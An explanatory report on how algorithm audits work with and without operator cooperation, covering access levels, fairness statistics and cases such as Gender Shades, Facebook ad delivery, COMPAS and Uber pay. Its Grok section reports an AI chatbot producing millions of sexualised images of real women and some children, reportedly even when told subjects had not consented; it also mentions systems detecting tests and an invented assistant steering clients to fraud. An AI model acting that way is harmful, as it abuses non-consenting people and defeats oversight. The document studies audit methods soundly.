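# Algorithm audits with and without the operator's cooperation, and what each can find

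## Who audits algorithms and what they can see

An algorithm audit is a structured check of how an algorithm behaves, or how an organisation governs it, against a stated question or standard. The question may be narrow, such as whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes on some groups of faces than on others, or broad, such as whether a company follows its own policies on automated decisions. Hospitals, employers, advertisers, welfare agencies and social media companies use algorithms to rank people or content, and outsiders usually cannot see how the algorithms produce the rankings.

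Algorithm auditing takes its name from accounting but has few of accounting's fixed rules. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 report by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes a young market that auditors could enter without any assurance of their quality, and that had few specific standards outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation. In law and policy, "audit" can mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by an independent body with access to the data, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

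Companies have internal teams that audit their algorithms, and consultancies sell audits. Regulators also inspect systems. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, for example, found that the travel site Trivago weighted its rankings towards hotels that paid it higher commissions. Academics, journalists and campaign groups audit on their own initiative. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to learn what TikTok would recommend to them.

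*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how much access each type of auditor typically has. Internal teams can inspect everything. Trusted third parties have partial, controlled access, and regulators have partial or full access. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users can usually only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

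### Developers, deployers and consent

Often one organisation, the developer, builds an algorithm and another, the deployer, uses it on people. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for electronic health records, develops a model that predicts sepsis, and hospitals deploy it on their patients. By August 2025 the second version was in use at 731 hospitals, according to Epic figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A social media company generally builds the ranking system it runs, so it is both developer and deployer. "Operator" here means whoever controls the running system and its data, which may be the developer, the deployer or both.

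When one organization develops an algorithm and another uses it, either can consent to an audit without the other. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. They worked with a large academic hospital and used its records. They had no contact with the model's manufacturer until the analysis was complete, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. The developer can also give consent. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how Christo Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company that built candidate-screening models for employers. Pymetrics staff introduced them to the system and gave technical help with the code.

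What an auditor can find depends on which party cooperates, because each holds different information. DRCF observes that developers tend to know more about a system than the organisations that deploy it, and that deployers know more than regulators or the public. A hospital cannot share the inner workings of a model if the vendor never disclosed them, and the vendor may have no record of what happened to the patients its model scored.

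*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial advice firm runs another company's AI assistant, and the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has its own logs, the instructions it gave the assistant and a trace of the assistant's actions, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator who arrives afterwards starts with only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause, so the regulator's conclusion is the least certain of the three.

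### Cooperative and adversarial audits

In a cooperative audit, the operator agrees to give outside auditors data, access or staff time. An adversarial audit is done without the operator's consent, but the term doesn't imply ill will or an attack on the system. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, applies the word "adversarial" to reviews of public-facing systems that need no special access. By these definitions the hospital study was cooperative, since the hospital controlled the running system and its records, even though the vendor had no part in it.

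Other writers classify audits differently, so the same term can mean different things in different sources. The pymetrics auditors called their work a "cooperative audit", but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) calls the same study an internal audit. This matches the Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, which uses "internal" or "second-party" for audits that independent auditors carry out together with the developers. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) instead reserves "internal" for auditors whom the company employs, and has separate classes for cooperative and external audits. The meaning of "third-party" also varies. Eticas Foundation uses it for adversarial audits, whereas the trusted third parties in the scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues work under access that the company controls.

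How deeply an auditor can examine a system is also separate from whether the operator consents. An auditor can read source code without the operator's help if enough of it is available. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) did this for the social network X from outside the company, using part of the codebase and without access to the company's engineers or undisclosed settings.

### What an auditor may hold

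The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them as follows.

- Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word.
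- White-box access opens the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training has set), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input), and the ability to train it further.
- Outside-the-box access concerns what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the results of the developer's own tests.

Authors also define these terms differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines it to include the source code and the training procedure but typically not the data. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, grey-box access means seeing the deployer's logs and prompts but not the model, which is close to the reverse of the definition above. So when a company announces that auditors had "white-box" or "grey-box" access, the term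 alone doesn't make clear what they received.

The researchers in the hospital study had the algorithm's inputs and outputs. The inputs were a year of insurance claims for each patient, covering age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The outputs were risk scores. The researchers also knew the label, which is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. In this case it was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, used as a proxy for the patient's need for care. They had outcome data too, which are records of what later happened to the people scored, including diagnoses, laboratory results and actual spending. An auditor may also have access to the model's internals, the organisation's documents, and staff who can explain why they built the system as they did.

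The table lists common audit designs alongside these holdings. Some audits differ from the pattern, often because the auditor finds a substitute for what is missing.

| Audit design | Consent needed from | Auditor usually holds | Auditor usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping public pages, or running fake accounts | Nobody | Outputs; inputs of the auditor's own making | Label, outcome data, internals, documents |
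| Collecting data from volunteer users | The users | Inputs and outputs for those users | Label, outcome data, internals, documents |
| Querying a public system with a prepared test set | Nobody | Inputs, outputs, and correct answers for the test cases | Outcome data on real users, internals, documents |
| Analysing a deployer's records | Deployer | Inputs, outputs, outcome data, sometimes the label | Internals, the developer's staff |
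| Reviewing code and data with the developer's help | Developer | Internals, label, training data, staff | Outcome data, unless a deployer adds it |
| Reviewing governance | Operator | Policies, documents, interviews | Direct evidence of the system's behaviour |

Academic audits mostly fall near the top of this table. Of the 62 studies that Bandy (2021) reviewed in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, 30 used direct scraping and only four audited code. Code audits are rare, according to Bandy, because many of the algorithms that interest researchers are proprietary and their code is unavailable. Auditors can sometimes find substitutes for outcome data. When Eticas Foundation audited VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, it could not obtain the original database. It found a public record of homicide victims that partly overlapped with the database and, through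 a charity, reached women who had suffered such violence.

### AUC, calibration and false negatives

Audits of systems that predict something about people rely on a few statistical measures. The most common in medicine is the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

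Suppose a model scores four patients. The two who later develop sepsis scored 80 and 40, and the two who stay well scored 60 and 20. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a sick patient and a well one (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

A false negative is a person who has the outcome but whom the algorithm did not flag. If the hospital sends an alert for every score of 50 or more, the patient with 80 triggers one and the patient with 40 does not. The hospital misses one of the two sick patients, a miss rate of 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 30 would catch both, but the AUC would still be 0.75 because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model can therefore have a good AUC and still miss many cases. Wong and colleagues compared four health systems at the cut-off where Epic's newer sepsis model caught 60% of cases in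 each, and so missed 40%. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four.

A risk score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Obermeyer and colleagues write this as E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B], where E is an average, Y the outcome, R the risk score, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. Suppose 100 patients from each of two groups all have a score of 70. If both groups go on to cost an average of $5,000 a year, the score is calibrated for cost. If the first group averages two chronic illnesses and the second three, the same score is not calibrated for health, and it understates how ill the second group is. An auditor therefore has to decide which outcome to test, and the one the developer chose may not be the one that patients or doctors care about.

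An auditor who sees only an algorithm's inputs and outputs can compare the scores of two groups, but can't tell whether the scores were right without knowing the outcomes, such as who fell ill or who repaid the loan. For some tasks, such as matching faces, a test set with known answers can supply this information. It is harder to get for predictions about people's lives, because someone has to wait for the outcome and record it.

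### Why operators refuse and why auditors ask

Operators give several reasons for keeping auditors out. The most familiar is commercial secrecy. Companies compete on their data and model designs, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that competition has made AI companies more restrictive about both. Operators also cite security. NTIA points out that outside access can expose trade secrets and the controls that a company relies on to prevent misuse. A third reason is the privacy of the people in the data. An audit of a lending system for discrimination might need personal details of loan applicants, who never agreed to take part in an audit.

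The DRCF adds that people can manipulate an algorithm once they know how it works, and that competing firms could use details of pricing algorithms to collude. Some companies have also disputed that deep access is useful. Google, lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, call that claim unsubstantiated.

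Auditors want access mainly to explain what they find. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, outside researchers can document a disparity but can only guess at its cause without the training data, the objective and the prediction method. The DRCF similarly distinguishes empirical audits, which measure a system's effects, from technical audits, which examine its data, code and methods to find the source of a fault. *Access Denied* (2025) treats comparing rates between groups as only the first and least invasive step, and also calls for documentation of a model's features and the decisions behind its development.

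How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is testing. NTIA accepts that inputs and outputs may be enough to test for unlawful discrimination. For the misuse of advanced AI, one organisation told the agency that auditors should have whatever a malicious actor would have after stealing the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* sets black-box access as the minimum for any audit, arguing that queries yield concrete evidence about the particular system under review. However, DRCF warns that a test may not reproduce the exact conditions under which an algorithm runs.

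Access can also make an auditor less credible. *Auditing Recommender Systems* reports that critics of the pymetrics study objected that the researchers had taken funding from the company and had limited the audit to technical matters. The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for the wider danger that an inadequate audit gives false assurance and lets a company claim credit for scrutiny it never really faced.

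## Tests from outside without the operator's consent

An auditor who has no agreement with the operator can still gather a good deal of evidence if the system deals with the public or shows its results openly. The auditor usually takes an ordinary role, such as job applicant, user, reader, advertiser or software customer, and records what the system does.

### How the tests work

A paired test checks whether one attribute changes a decision. The auditor submits many pairs of applications that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's name, but otherwise match in every relevant respect, and compares the answers. Social scientists used this method on people long before anyone used it on software. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding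 names received 50% more callbacks on average than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. A later experiment tested Airbnb hosts in the same way. If an algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input, even one pair with different results proves that the attribute mattered for that applicant.

Sock puppets are accounts that an auditor creates to imitate users. The auditor gives them all the same age, location and device, splits them into groups, has one group behave differently (by watching more videos about dieting, say), and records what the platform shows each group. Two accounts that behave identically will still see somewhat different posts, so the auditor needs identical pairs to measure how much variation is due to chance. The Wall Street Journal's 100 TikTok accounts were sock puppets. Such accounts can show how a system responds to a behaviour, but not how many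 real users behave that way.

Scraping captures real activity. A program downloads public posts or pages, and the auditor classifies and counts them. But the auditor cannot control the inputs and misses anything private or already deleted.

Some auditors buy the service they are testing. Advertising platforms, for example, report to each customer how many people saw an ad and what kinds of people they were, so an auditor who buys ads gets these reports too. Others use an application programming interface (API), through which customers send data to a model and get its answers back. These auditors submit cases whose correct answers they already know and count the errors in each group.

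According to Cen and Alur, tests that use only inputs and outputs need no proprietary code or data, cost relatively little to repeat, and still work after the developer changes the model. They suit questions that the outputs can answer, such as whether two groups get different results, whether a system produces harmful material, or whether a company has kept a public promise. Cen and Alur add that these tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors often lack the base rate (how common a result is among real users) as well as the label and outcome data.

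Cen and Alur also argue that these tests show exactly how an algorithm would behave in practice, whereas a human recruiter may act differently under observation. Their argument holds only if the operator can't recognise the auditor. As an example of a manipulated test, Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose engine software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran.

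### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used an API test on software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets had too few people with darker skin (79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin), so the researchers built their own from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped as lighter or darker.

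In April and May 2017 they submitted the photographs to all three services. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set, accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
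|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

The auditors had sent their paper to the three original companies in December 2017, before publishing it with the companies' names. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own test, but it had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Amazon disputed its result, arguing that the auditors had used an old version of its software and tested the analysis of facial features, which is a different task from matching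 one face to another.

The audit probably prompted the improvements, given the timing and the companies' own announcements. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and their error rates may also have been falling. The improvements were also specific to one task. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms for matching faces, it found false-match rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

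Buolamwini and Gebru could rule out photograph quality as the explanation for the gap. The European photographs were generally of better quality than the African ones, but the South African photographs were comparable to the European ones and included people of many skin types. The same pattern appeared among the 437 people in them, and every mistake that Microsoft's software made there was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers could not investigate the cause further, because none of the companies had disclosed its training data. They suggested that skin colour itself might not be responsible, and that darker skin might be associated with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in that data.

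### Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget, and Facebook's system then decides which members of that audience see the ad. In March 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) examined whether the delivery system could produce a skewed audience even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

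Researchers bought job ads with the same target audience and budget, ran them at the same time, and varied only the content. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

Facebook told advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They uploaded a target audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that the region in Facebook's report indicated the viewer's race. They then swapped the regions and ran the ads again, in case people in different places used Facebook differently.

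The study also partly identified a cause. The researchers made the pictures in some ads almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these ads to audiences skewed much like those for the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the skew must have come at least partly from Facebook's automated analysis of the images. Facebook replied that it had already changed its targeting tools, was examining its delivery system and was exploring further changes.

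A skewed audience for job ads might reflect differences in who is qualified for the job. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men. The researchers found no comparable skew on LinkedIn. Facebook said that it understood the concerns and that its system used many signals to show people the ads that would interest them most. The researchers could not follow what happened after people saw the ads, so it remains unknown how many interviews or jobs anyone missed as a result.

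In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over discrimination in housing ads and settled the case the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. As an ad runs, the system compares the mix of people who have seen it with that of people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. The settlement required Meta, by the end of 2023, to bring that difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex and 81% when measured by estimated race. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance.

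Guidehouse could verify whether Meta met the targets, but not whether the targets were the right ones. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, again using only what any advertiser can see. Their tests confirmed that the system reduced the skew, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an ad for the same budget.

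They also criticised the settlement's terms. The targets are based on how many times an ad appears, so showing it repeatedly to the same few women can count as progress. The targets also allow Meta to remove a disparity by reducing access for everyone. Suppose an ad for a flat reaches 300 of 1,000 eligible men and 100 of 1,000 eligible women. Cutting the number of men to 100 would balance the audience without any more women seeing the ad.

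### Images that Grok made on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns X. Users can tag Grok's account under any post and ask it to alter a photograph, and in late 2025 it posted the results publicly. From late December, many people used it to alter real photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Outsiders could count these images because they were public.

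Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, published one of the earliest counts, *Grok Unleashed* (2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, and used a Google AI model to classify them. The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 2% as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A manual check of 100 images produced similar figures for clothing.

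Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count 4.4 million images over nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The journalists ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

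The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. It estimated from this that 3,002,712 of the 4.6 million images were sexualised, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The shares differ largely because the groups counted different things. The journalists counted only women, while CCDH included men and children and treated swimwear as sexualised. CCDH's overall figure has a margin of sampling error of only about 0.7 percentage points, because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. Its estimate for children is much less precise, because it extrapolates from 101 sexualised images of children in the sample to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to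 28,000, even if the software judged every age correctly.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) restates that estimate as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category. CCDH's own category was broader, and Bouchaud explicitly declined to make any legal assessment.

None of the counts measured consent either. The nearest evidence is Bouchaud's finding that 97.5% of people who tagged Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post, but that figure covers all requests to Grok, including ordinary questions.

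X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times. On 8 January, X restricted image-making on the platform to paying users, and the following week it said that nobody could use Grok's account there to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports from a second round of measurements that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still be used to make images that were far more explicit. Outsiders could test those services with their own requests, but they couldn't count the images other people were making there in private. X was also slow to remove images it had already published. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million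 sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations before the two larger estimates came out. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its case on 12 January to establish whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and protected its users (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom has legal powers that campaign groups lack, but it also planned to test the system from outside. Its researchers would examine X and Grok in February and March with accounts and devices that the regulator managed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

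The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints after X changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age. The article also cites tests by Reuters in which Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

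The European Commission's own investigation had produced no decision by early December 2026. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. The outside counts gave regulators evidence to compare with that rating. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article.

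### How many trials a test needs

The disparities in *Gender Shades* were so large that a few dozen faces in each group would have revealed them. Smaller differences require far more data. Suppose an auditor suspects that a hiring system rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. The auditor has to choose two error rates in advance. A 5% significance level means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and 80% power means having an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the suspected size. The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is:

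n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The result is 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,840 trials per group and 7,680 in all.

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. About 200 trials per group are enough to tell 10% from 20%, but telling 10% from 11% takes nearly 15,000. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred posts shown to one sock puppet are not independent, because the early ones influence the later ones. They therefore provide less information than one post shown to each of a hundred accounts. Paired tests can need fewer trials, because each application is compared with its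 twin.

Operators can considerably influence what outsiders find by limiting queries and closing accounts, even if they never refuse an audit. At a limit of 50 queries a day, one account would take about five months to complete 7,680 trials, and the operator might update the system several times during that period. Using more accounts would be faster but might break the platform's rules. If the operator closed the auditor's accounts after 500 trials per group, the chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 12% would fall from 80% to about 17%. The auditor would most likely report no significant difference, and the operator could cite that as evidence that no difference exists.

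X has resisted outside audits. Elon Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from the platform, but a court later dismissed the case. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images, a problem that Marsh says extends well beyond Grok.

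## Records obtained through law, donation or leaks

An operator's records can supply the outcome data that outside tests usually lack, and can show what the operator earned from its decisions. Auditors have obtained such records without the operator or vendor volunteering them, through public-records laws, data-protection laws, user donations and leaks.

### Public-records requests: the COMPAS risk score

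Public-records laws require government bodies to release documents on request. When a public agency uses a private vendor's software, an auditor can get the software's scores from the agency rather than the vendor. Sometimes auditors can also use these laws to obtain the model itself, as happened with a welfare-fraud model from Rotterdam. The laws do not cover private employers or lenders, and their strength varies by place.

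In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica audited COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The US company Northpointe developed the score, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, 11,757 of them before trial. Because nobody had to volunteer, the data had no volunteer bias, but they covered only one county.

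The journalists then assembled their own outcome data by downloading about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matching them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their analysis of prediction errors covered 7,214 people, including the two groups below.

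| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, which the last row roughly supports. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this standard predictive parity. Calibration is slightly different because it has to hold at each separate score. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was calibrated, and Chouldechova found that it approximately satisfied both standards. ProPublica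 accepted that about 60% of higher-risk ratings were correct in each group, but answered that the mistakes still affected the two groups unequally.

Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova proved that no score can meet both standards when base rates differ, unless it makes no mistakes. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and is right about 60% of the people it flags.

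| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 160 ÷ 600 = 27% |

To raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, the tool would have to flag 240 people who do not reoffend. Only half of the 480 people flagged in group B would then reoffend, so a flag would mean less there than in group A. The general relationship is:

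FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. With the overall PPV (61%) and FNR (37%) from ProPublica's data applied to both groups, the difference in base rates alone would produce false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap in false positive rates was wider, and the false negative rates also differed, so the arithmetic made some imbalance unavoidable but not the exact imbalance observed.

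*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for calibration. A calibrated score can give reoffenders the same average score in both groups, and do the same for non-reoffenders, only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Which standard should come first depends on how a court uses the score, and more access to COMPAS would not have settled that choice. A judge who sees two defendants with the same rating needs it to mean the same thing for both. But Chouldechova shows that where a high rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are punished more heavily in one group than in the other.

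ProPublica also published its data, which allowed others to find a mistake that Northpointe had missed when it used the same files in its rebuttal. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had dropped people whom they could not follow for two years, but only if those people had not reoffended, so they wrongly kept 998 reoffenders. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the predictive value from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

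The records had two gaps that better processing could not fill. They showed arrests rather than crimes, so the outcome data are skewed if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. They also lacked Northpointe's formula, so ProPublica had to make assumptions about how the score uses age and other factors. It estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar age, sex, criminal history and later offending, but different assumptions may remove the effect of race.

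### Personal-data requests: Uber drivers' pay

European and UK data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. An auditor can learn little about an algorithm from one person's copy, but can combine many. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request their data. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver.

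Uber used to charge by time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and it bars drivers from asking. The files contained passengers' fares, so the researchers could calculate Uber's share of each trip.

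After the change, Uber's mean share stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reports the rise from 25% to 29% without saying that this is the median. Uber's claim of a stable average is also correct, but the average doesn't show that Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, yet it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

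Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38% after it introduced dynamic pricing, from £8.47 (January 2020 to February 2022) to £11.70. They do not report adjusting that figure for inflation, which may explain part of the rise.

Uber drivers' pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures are adjusted for inflation, but fuel, insurance and other costs have not been deducted. They include all the time a driver was logged in and available, as a UK employment tribunal did. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

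Pay also became harder to predict from past trips. A model trained on trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, but one trained on 2022 trips failed completely to predict pay in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips did work for 2024, so drivers may be able to relearn which trips pay well.

According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said, "We do not recognise the figures in this report." It added that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from the year before, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of how Uber and the driver split the fares. Neither point refutes the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if drivers work more hours or Uber recruits more of them, and a weekly summary does not show Uber's share of a particular trip.

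The sample is a more serious limitation. The UK has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 in the sample had signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they may have had more problems than most. The proportions of men and women were close to other estimates for the workforce, but the sampled drivers were somewhat younger. The large number of trips does not make up for the small number of drivers, because one driver's trips are not independent of each other. Binns and colleagues also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in passenger demand or in the number of drivers.

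Even with a legal right to the data, the researchers depended on how Uber recorded it. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time. In February 2022 the field for the original fare stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and it didn't show this again until a year later, which left a gap in the figures for Uber's share. The researchers checked the field's meaning with drivers and passengers. Platforms often answered requests only after complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

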